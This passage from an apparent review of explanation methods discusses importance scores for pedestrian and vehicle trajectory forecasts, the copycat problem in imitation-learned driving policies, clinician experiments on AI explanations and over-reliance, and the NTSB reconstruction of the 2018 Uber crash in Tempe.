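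Replacing the target's past with a motionless track can inflate that past's score, because such a track is badly misleading if the target was walking. On the basketball data, replacing the removed parts with randomly drawn ones led to the same conclusions, which partly answers this objection. Neighbors may still influence where people go despite their near-zero scores, because the networks may have failed to learn that influence.

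*Scene-Aware Explainable Multimodal Trajectory Prediction* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used the same kind of replacement and found the opposite ranking. The network was trained on the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a large collection of US traffic scenes with one second of history each. The map scored highest, followed by traffic signals, neighbors and, last, the target's own past. Liu and colleagues explain that the past is redundant once the network has the map.

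Redundancy alone can't explain this ranking, because Shapley values divide the credit for shared information among the parts that contain it. The map must also have supplied information that the track did not. The motionless track may have helped, because it can still show where the vehicle is on the map, and that position suggests a lane and a direction. Liu and colleagues note that the ranking fits human driving experience, which makes it plausible but doesn't show that it is faithful to the model.

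### Neighbors that make forecasts worse

Makansi and colleagues kept only the most helpful neighbor in each scene, so their summary could not show which neighbors made a forecast worse. Jost, Paparusso and colleagues (2026), in *Super Agents and Confounders*, estimated a Shapley value for every neighbor. These values explain a score that is high when the network gave the real path a low probability, so a neighbor counts as helpful if its presence lowers the score.

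They then ran each network with no neighbors, all neighbors, and only the helpful neighbors. The table shows the errors in meters. These errors can be compared only within a row because the datasets use different measures.

| Network | No neighbors | All neighbors | Only helpful neighbors |
|---|---|---|---|
| QEANet | 1.116 | 1.053 | 0.961 |
| LAformer | 1.024 | 0.948 | 0.882 |
| BeTop | 1.221 | 0.988 | 0.912 |
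| MTR | 0.893 | 0.700 | 0.695 |
| EDA | 0.841 | 0.673 | 0.667 |

For QEANet, the helpful neighbors alone lowered the best-of-ten error by 0.155 meters, but all neighbors together lowered it by only 0.063 meters. The other neighbors therefore canceled about 60 percent of the benefit. When Jost and colleagues added neighbors one by one, starting with the most helpful, the error first fell and then rose. The rise was much smaller on scenes from the training data, which suggests that the network had memorized irrelevant details of those scenes.

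No car could achieve the error of 0.961 meters, because identifying the helpful neighbors requires knowing the real path in advance. Choosing them in hindsight also exaggerates the benefit. Even if every neighbor shifted the forecast at random, keeping only those that happened to improve it would lower the error. It is unclear how much of QEANet's gain comes from this effect.

The harm from unhelpful neighbors also varies between networks. MTR and EDA, which Jost and colleagues trained on Waymo data, benefited much more from information about neighbors than QEANet did, and leaving out the unhelpful ones improved their forecasts by less than a centimeter. BeTop, which forecasts two road users jointly, also used Waymo data, but unhelpful neighbors worsened its forecasts by 0.076 meters. The claim that many neighbors make forecasts worse is therefore well supported for some networks but not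 for trajectory predictors in general.

Another experiment compared five copies of QEANet that differed only in the random numbers used in training. When one copy ran repeatedly on the same scene, its results were consistent about which neighbors helped. Different copies, however, agreed about as often as chance would predict. If each copy's result for a neighbor were a coin flip, all five would agree on one neighbor in 16 on average.

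The copies were almost equally accurate, with a standard deviation of one centimeter in their errors, so an accuracy test would not reveal the disagreement. A developer who finds that one copy's forecasts benefit from a cyclist's track can't assume the same of another copy.

The comparison counts only whether a neighbor helped or hurt, not by how much. A distant parked car might improve one copy's forecast by a millimeter and worsen another's by the same amount. Such disagreements matter little for safety, and the experiment doesn't show how many of the disagreements were this small.

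As a remedy, Jost and colleagues added an information bottleneck that limits how much the network can learn about neighbors. The bottleneck lowered QEANet's error slightly, to 1.042 meters, but raised LAformer's from 0.948 to 0.985. Which neighbors helped still varied between copies of MTR with the bottleneck.

### Road users that people consider relevant

Attribution shows which road users affect a network, but not which ones should. For *Causal Agents*, Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (2022) had five people watch each 20-second scene from Waymo's validation data and mark every road user that could influence the driver of the recording vehicle. Labelers were asked to include doubtful cases, and a road user counted as causal if at least one of them marked it. In a line of cars, they were supposed to mark only the car directly ahead.

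On average, 13 percent of the road users in a scene were causal. About a quarter of these had only one vote, which shows how subjective the judgment is. Roelofs and colleagues then deleted the non-causal road users and reran several networks. The forecasts should have stayed the same, since a driver would not have reacted to the deleted road users.

For a network called MultiPath++, the average error rose only from 0.376 to 0.395 meters, because better forecasts in 43 percent of scenes offset much of the increase in others. The average absolute change was 0.141 meters, or 37.5 percent of the original error. Across all the networks, it was between 25 and 38 percent. The error changed little in most scenes, but by several meters in a few. In one scene, the network no longer forecast the right turn that the vehicle made.

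The networks responded more to causal road users. Deleting them changed the error by 0.145 meters on average, compared with 0.051 meters for deleting an equal number of other road users. But the error is hard to interpret after a causal road user is deleted, because the right forecast for the altered scene may be further from the recorded path. For example, if a driver braked for a cyclist, a good network should stop forecasting the braking once the cyclist is deleted, which would increase its error.

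Deleting most of the road users can also create unusually empty scenes, and the networks may have reacted to that instead of to the loss of any particular vehicle. Roelofs and colleagues suggest that forecasts also shift because networks use other vehicles to infer where the road is. After the deletions, some forecasts violated the rules of the road even though the networks still had the map. If so, a high score for a row of parked cars could be faithful to the network and expose a fault in it. In one network, leaving out random stationary road users during training reduced the average shift from 25.1 to 22.3 percent of the error and made forecasts more accurate.

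Jost and colleagues compared these labels with their own scores for MTR. Causal road users improved the forecast only slightly more often than chance, and the others did so about as often as chance. Deleting the causal ones shifted MTR's error by 62 percent, compared with 13 percent for the others. MTR therefore responded strongly to the causal road users, but often without making its forecasts more accurate.

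### How much of the past matters

All these scores apply to a road user's track as a whole, so they can't show whether the last half second mattered more than the first. Few studies directly score segments of a driving history. The closest, *What the Constant Velocity Model Can Teach Us About Pedestrian Motion Prediction* (Schöller, Aravantinos and colleagues, 2019), scores single time steps in pedestrians' tracks.

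The study used videos from campuses and pedestrian zones. Each network received seven past movements of 0.4 seconds each and forecast the next 4.8 seconds. Schöller and colleagues reduced the forecast to one number f by adding up the sizes of the predicted movements. They then calculated the share of each past time step t in the network's sensitivity:

share(t) = Σᵢ‖∇ₜf(Hᵢ)‖ / Σₛ Σᵢ‖∇ₛf(Hᵢ)‖

Here Hᵢ is the history of pedestrian i, ∇ₜf is the gradient for the movement at time t, and the sum over s covers all past time steps. In a simple network, the latest movement had a share of 68 percent, the one before it 8 percent, and each of the other five between 4 and 6 percent. In a more advanced network called RED, the latest movement had a share of 80 percent.

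Each of the six older movements seems unimportant by itself, but their combined share is 32 percent in the simple network and 20 percent in RED. They would look much more important if they were scored as one segment, although that score could be lower than the sum of their shares, because the formula ignores signs and opposite effects might cancel.

Schöller and colleagues also retrained both networks with only the latest movement as input. The average errors didn't increase (0.41 meters instead of 0.42 for the simple network, and 0.40 instead of 0.41 for RED). Retraining shows whether older movements are needed for accurate forecasts, while the gradients show whether the original network responds to them. Together, the results suggest that the original networks responded to older movements, but that this didn't make their forecasts more accurate.

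Other studies shortened the input history of trained networks without retraining them. In *Evaluating Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction Methods with Respect to Autonomous Driving*, Uhlemann, Fent and Lienkamp (2023) gave five networks only the latest one or two time steps and found no significant improvement when they supplied a few more. They filled most of the missing entries with zeros, which could also represent a pedestrian who has just started walking, so these tests measure the effect of a false history as well as a missing one.

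Zabolotnii and colleagues tested shorter histories because a car often detects a pedestrian only when she is already close. They gave their networks the latest two, four or eight time steps, which are 0.4 seconds apart. The table shows the best-of-five errors in meters.

| Network | 2 time steps | 4 time steps | 8 time steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| PECNet | 2.04 | 1.82 | 1.64 |
| SGNet | 2.19 | 1.48 | 1.39 |
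| GATraj | 1.28 | 1.17 | 1.13 |
| MUSE-VAE | 1.91 | 1.96 | 1.91 |

PECNet kept improving as the history got longer, while SGNet and GATraj gained little from the four oldest time steps. MUSE-VAE, which also receives a map, gained almost nothing from time steps before the latest two. Some of the errors with short histories may have occurred because the networks were not trained on such input. An average over hours of traffic is also a poor guide to rare moments. If most pedestrians walk straight ahead, a history that matters only when someone hesitates at the curb will hardly affect the average.

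A segment score could examine that moment directly, but replacement values for movement are hard to choose. Suppose a pedestrian slows steadily from 1.4 to 0.6 meters per second during the last half second before a forecast. She covers 0.5 meters in that time, but would have covered 0.7 at her earlier speed. Replacing the slowdown with constant speed puts her 0.2 meters closer to the road, so the score combines the effects of her slowing and her position. Also moving her earlier track back by 0.2 meters would keep her current position but change her position in every earlier segment. Anyone reporting such a score should say which replacement they used.

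### Driving policies that copy their own past

When a network forecasts what other people will do, it is often reasonable for it to rely heavily on their latest movement. This is more dangerous in a driving policy, a network that chooses the car's own actions. Developers often train policies to imitate recorded human drivers. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) introduced the term "copycat problem" for a policy's learned tendency to repeat the previous action instead of responding to the road.

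The paper suggests that the problem arises when the driver's successive actions are strongly correlated and the previous action can be inferred from the policy's input. Two successive camera images can be enough for that. This explains why policies given a history sometimes drive worse than policies given only the latest image, a result that had surprised several researchers.

*Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* (2021) illustrates the problem with a car at a red light. Suppose the driver waits for 30 seconds and the recording has ten actions per second. A policy that always repeats the driver's previous action is wrong only once in about 300 actions, when the light turns green. But when the policy drives the car, it repeats its own previous action, which was to wait, so the car never moves.

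Importance scores could help find this fault. If the latest movement scores high and the traffic light scores close to zero when the light changes, the policy is probably copying. At most other moments, the same scores would be unremarkable, because a good driver also continues what she was doing. Averaging the scores over a whole drive would therefore hide the problem. A developer can confirm that the policy is copying by changing the light to green in the input, leaving the history unchanged, and checking whether the policy's action changes.

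In standard datasets, a car's future path depends so strongly on how it is already moving that copying is hard to detect. Zhou, Shi and Li (2025), in *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner*, built a test from Waymo scenes that breaks this link. They kept the first second of each scene but gave the car new destinations, which it could reach by turning left or right, going straight or changing lanes. A policy that merely extends the car's past movement can't reach all of them.

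Researchers have also changed how they train policies. Zhou and colleagues describe a method that hides the car's past positions in half of the training examples, so that the policy has to use other information. *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (Chuang, Yang and colleagues, 2022) instead presents a network meant to prevent copying, which outperformed earlier remedies in a driving simulator. Policies still need some history, because a single image doesn't show how fast other vehicles are moving.

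### Attribution patterns as a warning signal

Developers usually study importance scores after a network has made an error. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Attribution Predict Risk?*, tested whether the pattern of scores could warn of errors in advance. They studied three planners that turn images from six cameras directly into a path for the car. Their method divides the images into small regions and looks for a set of regions S with a high value of

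F(S) = −λ₁‖ŷ(S) − ŷ‖ + λ₂‖ŷ(V without S) − ŷ‖

V is the set of all regions, ŷ is the planned path for the full images, ŷ(S) is the path when only the regions in S remain, and λ₁ and λ₂ are weights. F is high if the regions in S are enough to preserve the path and removing them changes it. Each region's score is the amount it adds to F when the method selects it.

Yang and colleagues suspected that a planner is less reliable when it depends on a small part of what the cameras show. They measured how concentrated the scores were across all the images, within each image and between cameras, and used these three numbers to predict errors. A planned path counted as a collision if it overlapped the recorded position of an obstacle.

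The predicted risk was higher for the plan with a collision in about 77 percent of random pairs of one plan with a collision and one without, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The result was almost the same on scenes not used to fit the prediction. Using the number and arrangement of objects in the scene instead of the scores gave only 55 to 64 percent, so the scores contained information beyond how crowded the road was. With a different attribution method, the figure fell to between 64 and 73 percent.

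The link with the size of the error was weaker, with a rank correlation of about 0.3. When Yang and colleagues flagged the tenth of plans with the highest predicted error, about 40 percent of the flagged plans were among the tenth with the largest actual errors. All the plans were for recorded scenes, so no car followed them and no other driver could react. The study scores regions of camera images, so it doesn't show whether concentrated scores in a pedestrian's past movements would be a warning sign.

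The method is far too slow to use in a moving car, since explaining one plan took between 174 and 1,270 seconds, depending on the planner. Developers could still use it to choose which plans from recorded drives to review first. They would find large errors about four times as often in the tenth of plans it flags as in plans picked at random.

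## Experiments with clinicians and other users

An experiment on explanations needs a comparison group that sees the same predictions without the explanations. If that group gets no AI help, the experiment can't separate the effect of the explanations from the effect of the predictions.

In *A Clinical Decision Support System for Sleep Staging Tasks With Explanations*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2022) studied sleep technicians, who assign each 30 seconds of an EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity, to one of five stages of sleep or wakefulness. The technicians' accuracy, measured by an F1 score averaged over the stages, was 43.2 out of 100 when they worked unaided and 68.0 with an AI system that explained its predictions. On another set of recordings, they scored 60.2 with the predictions alone and 61.3 with the explanations as well, so almost all of the benefit seems to have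 come from the predictions.

### Highlighted stretches of a recording

Few experiments have tested whether highlighting parts of a time series improves decisions, and this one comes closest to testing segment scores. The system highlighted stretches of the EEG where the network's gradients were large. It also drew boxes around patterns that technicians look for, such as sleep spindles (short bursts of fast waves), so the experiment can't separate the effect of the highlights from that of the boxes.

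In an experiment with nine technicians, the explanations raised the scores of the four least experienced from 56.8 to 60.6. They also helped when technicians judged 30-second stretches without seeing what came before or after (50.3 compared with 46.6). The evidence for these gains is thin, because Hwang and colleagues give two different P values for the less experienced group, 0.05 and 0.02, and the technicians could probably guess that the experiment was testing the explanations.

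The network misclassified 121 of the 392 stretches in the test. Technicians noticed 28.5 percent of these errors both with and without explanations, although seven of the nine said that the system had helped them review the predictions. The marked regions evidently helped one technician discover that the network sometimes mistook traces of sweating for the slow waves of deep sleep. From then on, the technician checked these regions for this error.

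Barnett, Guo and colleagues (2022) showed users similar past cases instead of highlights in *Improving Clinician Performance in Classification of EEG Patterns on the Ictal-Interictal-Injury Continuum*. Eight people with medical backgrounds, none of them EEG experts, sorted 100 recordings from intensive care into six categories. They did this twice, two weeks apart, once without help and once with the model's probability for each category and a similar recording from an earlier patient. With this help, accuracy rose from 47 to 71 percent and average decision time from 25 to 32 seconds. Nobody saw the probabilities alone, so the study doesn't show how much the similar recording added. Barnett and colleagues also chose recordings on which experts largely agreed, which are probably easier than those that cause doubt in practice.

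Examples may suit some users better than highlights. *Time Series Model Attribution Visualizations as Explanations* (2021) cites a user study whose results favored explanations by example over heatmaps from three attribution methods, including SHAP. The paper recommends displays other than heatmaps for non-experts.

Segments seem easier to read than separate scores for every time step. *CGS-Mask* (2023) presents a method that marks strips of consecutive time steps as important. In its pilot study, people had to identify the important features in a display with four features and ten time steps. They answered correctly 85 percent of the time with the strips, in about 6 seconds, compared with 41 percent and 19 seconds with numerical scores. The strips both grouped time steps and replaced numbers with marks, and either difference from the other displays could explain the result. The task tested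 whether people could read the display, not whether the scores were faithful or led to better decisions.

### Variable scores and drug doses

Experiments on treatment decisions have used importance scores for whole variables, such as blood pressure, without dividing them into periods of time. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) tested such scores with 86 intensive-care doctors. Each doctor read 16 descriptions of patients with sepsis and chose a dose of intravenous fluid and a dose of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. Depending on the patient, the doctors saw no advice, the doses that colleagues had chosen, the doses an AI system recommended, or the AI's doses with importance scores for the variables.

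The AI's recommendation shifted the average fluid dose by 90 milliliters per hour compared with no advice, and by 85 when the scores accompanied it. It shifted the average vasopressor dose by 0.05 micrograms per kilogram per minute with or without the scores. Colleagues' doses had a smaller effect, which was not statistically significant. Doctors took about the same time in all four conditions, so perhaps few of them studied the scores closely.

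There is no agreed correct dose for these patients, so the experiment measured how much the advice changed the doctors' decisions, not whether it improved treatment. An equal average shift also doesn't prove that the scores had no effect. A good explanation should make doctors follow sound advice more closely and unsound advice less closely, and these effects could cancel out. Some doctors commented that the highly ranked variables didn't seem physiologically plausible. Such scores were unlikely to persuade doctors, even if they were faithful to the model.

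*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to make the scores more plausible. The system recommends an insulin dose and lists the ten variables or pairs of variables that most influence it. With its help, junior clinicians chose doses significantly more accurately, while senior clinicians' accuracy hardly changed. Both groups became more confident.

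The way the system computes its scores makes this confidence harder to interpret. It works much like KernelSHAP but adds penalties for scores that conflict with medical knowledge. Three experts reviewed the explanations and helped refine the penalties until they agreed that the results made medical sense. The penalties change the explanation but not the model, so if the model relied on something medically unreasonable, they would tend to hide it from clinicians.

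### Plain recommendations and other cues

*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, October 2026) reports a larger experiment with 228 US critical care physicians, which compared forms of advice rather than segment scores. In the records of 6,928 patients, the AI system's recommendations had been better overall than the treatments doctors actually gave, but significantly worse in complex cases. The experiment used six complex decisions. Each physician received one of three types of advice, which differed in how much of the reasoning they left to the physician.

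Physicians who saw a plain recommendation chose the best treatment in 56.3 percent of decisions. If they had always followed the recommendation, they would have done so in only 31.8 percent. Physicians who received less prescriptive advice chose the best treatment in 42.9 percent. Sivaraman and colleagues think that weak recommendations helped because they prompted physicians to reconsider their own assessments.

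The system's own success rate was 31.8 percent. Beating it shows that the physicians didn't follow bad advice blindly, but not that they did better than they would have without advice. The difference of 13.4 percentage points between the two forms of advice is more informative. Designers often assume that giving experts information to reason with, such as importance scores, is safer than telling them what to do. In this experiment, the more directive advice led to better decisions. But directive advice can also do harm. In *Just Following AI Orders*, a biased system recommended whether to send medical help or the police to a mental health emergency. Both clinicians and lay people followed its biased recommendations, although their decisions without advice had not been biased.

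*Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues, 2026), a smaller study, looked at how such information enters a physician's reasoning. The researchers joined six intensive-care teams on morning rounds and interviewed members afterwards. They then asked 25 physicians in specialist training to think aloud while deciding how to treat four patients with sepsis, whose cases came from hospital records. For three of the patients, the physicians saw an AI display with some of eight kinds of information, such as a risk estimate, a recommended plan or the treatments given to similar patients.

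The cue most like a list of important variables showed up to three features that the patient shared with the 100 most similar patients. The researchers saw no sign that it influenced anyone, but a cue that showed unusual features did influence some physicians. For one patient, it flagged a history of heart valve disease, which is a reason for caution with fluids, although a recent heart scan had found no valve disease. Four of the five physicians who saw this cue looked for further evidence and decided that the patient could tolerate more fluid. None of the six who treated this patient without AI gave more than a liter.

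Merely mentioning a treatment also had a strong effect. Of the 19 physicians whose display mentioned drugs that remove excess fluid, 12 considered giving them to one patient and nine gave them. Only one of the six physicians without a display considered these drugs. Each combination of patient and display had five or six physicians, so the results can suggest how cues work but can't measure their effects precisely. Neither feature cue was an importance score, since both compared the patient with others instead of explaining a prediction. Still, the results fit the idea that a display is more useful when it highlights unexpected findings, which may be worth a second look. Highlighting low blood pressure adds little for a physician treating sepsis, who already knows that it matters.

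In the interviews, physicians also wanted to form their own impression first and consult the unusual features later, for instance if a patient wasn't improving. If an importance score appears together with an alarm, physicians see it before they have formed that impression.

### Over-reliance

Over-reliance means following a system's advice when it is wrong and one's own judgment would have been right. To measure it, researchers need to record a person's decision before and after the advice. Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues (2023), in *Rams, Hounds and White Boxes*, look at the cases in which the person was right at first and the system was wrong, and calculate

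kept / (kept + switched)

where "kept" is the number of cases in which the person held on to the right answer and "switched" is the number in which the person adopted the wrong one. If a doctor is right in 20 such cases and switches in five of them, the result is 0.75. Lower values mean more over-reliance.

Cabitza and colleagues applied this measure in two studies. In the first, 44 cardiology residents and specialists diagnosed 20 ECGs, recordings of the heart's electrical activity, with a simulated AI system that was right 70 percent of the time. A cardiologist wrote the explanations and made 40 percent of them wrong or only partly relevant. In the second, 12 radiologists examined 240 knee scans with a simulated system that was right 80 percent of the time and gave heatmaps as explanations. For some decisions, participants made their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's, and for others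 they saw the AI's first. The table shows the percentage of correct final diagnoses.

| Readers | AI diagnosis only | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| ECG, own diagnosis first, novices | 63 | 67 |
| ECG, own diagnosis first, experts | 68 | 69 |
| ECG, AI first, novices | 83 | 82 |
| ECG, AI first, experts | 82 | 82 |
| Knee scans, own diagnosis first, less experienced | 84 | 73 |
| Knee scans, own diagnosis first, more experienced | 85 | 80 |
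| Knee scans, AI first, less experienced | 81 | 83 |
| Knee scans, AI first, more experienced | 85 | 86 |

Explanations had no significant effect on accuracy in either study. But among readers who gave their own diagnosis first, explanations significantly increased over-reliance in both. In the ECG study, they also made readers more willing to give up a wrong diagnosis for a right one. The explanations therefore made the advice more persuasive whether or not it was correct, which helps explain why accuracy changed so little. People wrote the ECG explanations, so that study shows how readers respond to explanations in general and doesn't test how well an attribution method works.

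Over-reliance is most dangerous when a model is wrong in the same way for a whole group of patients, because explanations are supposed to reveal this kind of fault. The nearest test of this used images instead of time series. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) asked hospital clinicians in 13 US states to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from written case descriptions. According to The Hospitalist, a medical news outlet, 226 clinicians saw AI predictions with image-based explanations and 231 saw predictions alone.

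The clinicians' accuracy was 4.4 percentage points higher with a standard model and its explanations than without AI. Predictions from deliberately biased models lowered their accuracy by 11.3 points, and Jabbour and colleagues found that explanations didn't undo this harm. The clinicians had only a few cases in which to notice a pattern. A hospital team that worked with a model for months might recognize its bias, but patients would be at risk in the meantime.

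Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, tested whether physicians turn to explanations when advice looks wrong. Nineteen intensive-care physicians treated a mannequin in a simulated hospital room. They chose doses, saw an AI recommendation with four kinds of explanation, including importance scores for variables, and could then change their doses. The physicians looked at the screen more often when the recommendation was unsafe (962 looks, compared with 704 when it was safe), but looks at the recommendation itself accounted for almost all of the difference. Each explanation received an average of 94 looks with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice, and the experiment was too small to establish whether that difference was real.

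### Liking an explanation and using it well

Researchers often ask people whether they like an explanation, because this is much easier than measuring their decisions. The answers are evidence that an explanation is plausible, but not that it leads to better decisions. *CGS-Mask* surveyed 254 people aged 5 to 83, and more than 65 percent ranked its display first among six. For *SIM-ECG* (2021), a medical team compared highlighted ECGs from two versions of a network without knowing which was which, and always preferred the version trained with doctors' feedback.

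In the experiments on sepsis treatment, doctors' opinions of explanations were not linked to their behavior. In the 2023 experiment, how useful doctors rated the scores was unrelated to how closely they followed the accompanying advice. The ratings averaged only 2.2 out of 5 for doctors in training and 2.0 for senior doctors. In the eye-tracking experiment, doctors' ratings of each explanation were unrelated to how often they looked at it. Of the four explanations, they rated examples from the training data least useful, at 1.4 out of 4. Yet relative to their size on the screen, these examples drew the most attention, and the variable scores drew the least.

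Neither comparison directly measures how well people use explanations. A doctor who rates an explanation as useful because it exposed bad advice should follow that advice less, and a clear explanation may need only a glance. But the results make ratings a poor substitute for measuring decisions. Liking an explanation may even be a warning sign. *Painting the Black Box White* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2023) reports a questionnaire of 44 ECG readers in which the perceived quality of explanations was associated with trust in the system and a tendency to leave the decision to it.

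*Advances in the Interpretation of the Electrocardiogram by Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 review, reports that clinicians in cardiology also find highlighted ECGs somewhat helpful but seldom change a patient's treatment because of them. Clinicians feel reassured by the highlighting, but this is valuable only when the prediction is right.

### Validation or explanation

In *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2021), Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued that explanations of single predictions can't tell a clinician whether to trust them. Like Rudin, they objected that a heatmap shows which part of the input influenced a prediction but not what in that part mattered, and that people assume it was whatever they would have considered important. Doctors prescribe drugs whose mechanisms nobody fully understands, because trials have shown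 that they work. Ghassemi and her co-authors therefore wanted hospitals to rely on thorough validation, in which a model's accuracy is tested on new patients, including patients at other hospitals. They still considered explanations useful to developers and auditors who study a model as a whole.

Later work on ECGs supports their doubts about single explanations. In *Signal or noise?*, Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues (2026) applied 12 attribution methods to networks that detect nine heart conditions. Different families of methods produced maps with little in common, so what a cardiologist sees depends heavily on which method the developer picked. The researchers also trained ten networks for each condition that differed only in their random starting values. For most methods, the correlation between these networks' maps averaged 0.41 to 0.65. Some of this variation may reflect real differences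 between the networks, since equally accurate networks can rely on different parts of a heartbeat. However, the maps from three methods, including plain gradients, still resembled the originals in a randomization check.

One reply to Ghassemi and her co-authors is that validation can miss faults that explanations expose. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model that predicts deaths in intensive care and uses a visit from a priest as a strong predictor. A test on other patients from the same hospital would confirm that the predictor works, but the model could fail if the pattern of visits changed. This is a good argument for using explanations to examine models before hospitals adopt them, a use that Ghassemi and her co-authors accept. It doesn't show that a nurse needs an explanation with every alarm.

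Explanations have improved decisions in some experiments. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Those who saw the AI's predictions with explanations had a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on images with and without lesions) of 83.8 percent, compared with 79.1 percent for those who saw only predictions. Both groups found 90.4 percent of the diseased cases, so the explanations seem to have helped mainly by preventing false alarms. But the review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5 to 87.7 percent, and adding heatmaps raised it to 88.5 percent, which was not a significant further improvement.

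These positive results may not carry over to forecasts, because highlighting the evidence for a forecast does not make the forecast easier to check. A radiologist can look at a highlighted spot on an X-ray and judge whether it is a lesion, and a sleep technician can check a highlighted wave in the same way. A clinician who sees a highlighted hour of blood pressure can confirm that the pressure fell, but not that the patient's circulation will fail within 12 hours.

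Rudin offers a third reply, which is to build inherently interpretable models. The EEG study by Barnett and colleagues, which she co-authored, uses such a model. It classifies a recording by comparing it with real earlier cases, so the examples it displays are part of its calculation. This addresses doubts about faithfulness, but users can over-rely on a faithful explanation too.

Validation is also limited because it measures how often a model is right on average, while a clinician has to decide about one patient. If 90 percent of a model's alarms are correct, she still has to work out whether a particular alarm is among the other 10 percent. The technician who learned to look for sweat artifacts had found a way to do this. The experiments give no reason to expect that most users would manage it without help, and training them to recognize a model's known faults may help more than showing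 them scores alone.

Unlike clinicians at the bedside, engineers who review a driving model are looking for faults in it and have time to test what they suspect. *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)* recommends reviewing medical models in a similar way, by comparing the variables that contributed most to correct predictions with those that contributed most to errors. It cautions that the two lists may overlap.

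Experiments with clinicians therefore can't show whether segment scores help engineers. A direct test would give engineers several driving policies, some with the copycat problem. All the engineers would receive the recorded drives and the policies' errors, and half would also receive segment scores. The researchers would compare how many faulty policies each group identified, how long it took, and how often it mistook a sound policy for a faulty one.

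## Systems in use, a crash investigation and the law

A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, shows what investigators needed to find a fault in a self-driving car's forecast of a pedestrian's path. On the evening of March 18, 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted for self-driving tests struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road outside a crosswalk. A human operator sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the impact in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

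### Forecasts that kept starting over

The car's software sorted each object it detected into a class: vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other". It then forecast the object's path from its earlier positions and a goal that depended on its class. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, usually had the goal of continuing along that lane. An object in the class "other" had no goal, and the software treated it as stationary. The rule that harmed the forecasts most, described in the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, was that the software stopped using an object's earlier positions whenever the object's class changed.

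The woman's class changed many times while the car approached at about 44 miles per hour.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No path |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and moving along the left lane |
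| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Moving along the car's lane |

She was crossing the road, but none of these forecasts predicted that. At 3.9 and 2.5 seconds before impact, her classification had stayed the same long enough for the software to use a little of her tracking history, but it still forecast that she would follow the lane, as a vehicle or bicycle normally would. The software could have used her speed to forecast a crossing if it had continually classified her as a pedestrian, but it never did so.

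The software detected the danger 1.2 seconds before impact. It then held off braking for one second, a delay Uber had built in to avoid violent maneuvers after false alarms. By then, the braking the design allowed could no longer prevent the crash, so the software sounded an alert and planned only a gradual slowdown. The car hit her at 39 miles per hour.

If the software had made a correct forecast slightly earlier, the car could have stopped in time. The system was designed to brake at up to 7 meters per second squared, with braking building up at 5 meters per second cubed. At those limits, a car traveling at 44.6 miles per hour stops in about 42 meters. Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 50 meters from the point of impact 2.6 seconds before the crash, but only 22 meters away when the software detected the danger.

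The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. Her phone had distracted her, and she looked down for five of the last six seconds. The agency also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators. Volvo's emergency braking switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. In Volvo's simulations, that system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. An explanation of the forecast would have addressed only one of these failures.

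### What a score for her past movement would have shown

At 2.6 seconds before impact, the system had just changed the woman's class to bicycle, so its path calculation no longer used her movements between 5.2 and 2.7 seconds before impact. Overwriting those movements would not have changed the forecast, so a faithful importance score for them would have been zero. That score should have worried an engineer, because her progress across the road was the best evidence that she would reach the car's lane.

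The zero score alone would not have identified the fault, because the pedestrian networks that Schöller and colleagues studied also responded little to older movements, and ignoring those movements did not make their forecasts worse. The fault would have shown more clearly in scores that fell to zero every time the class changed and recovered while it stayed the same. To see this, the engineer would have had to score several forecasts per second and compare the scores with the classes.

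The score also depends on which part of the system the engineer explains. If she overwrites the laser scanner's readings instead of the stored positions, the object's class may change at a different moment, and the forecast may change too. The same two and a half seconds could then get a high score even though the path calculation did not use the woman's positions during that time.

The other fault in the forecasts was that the design, according to the NTSB, made no allowance for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk. Importance scores would not have exposed this fault, because they apply to parts of the input, and no part of the input corresponds to a possibility that the designers left out.

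The investigators found both faults using logs and knowledge of the design. Uber gave them the recorded data and a playback of what the sensors had detected, and they built the timeline from these. The software had reported no sensor or system failures during the trip, so error messages would not have helped. The investigators needed the object's class and the forecast at each moment, and the rule that connected them. Before the crash, engineers could have tested this rule by changing the class of a moving object in a recorded scene and checking whether the forecast changed.

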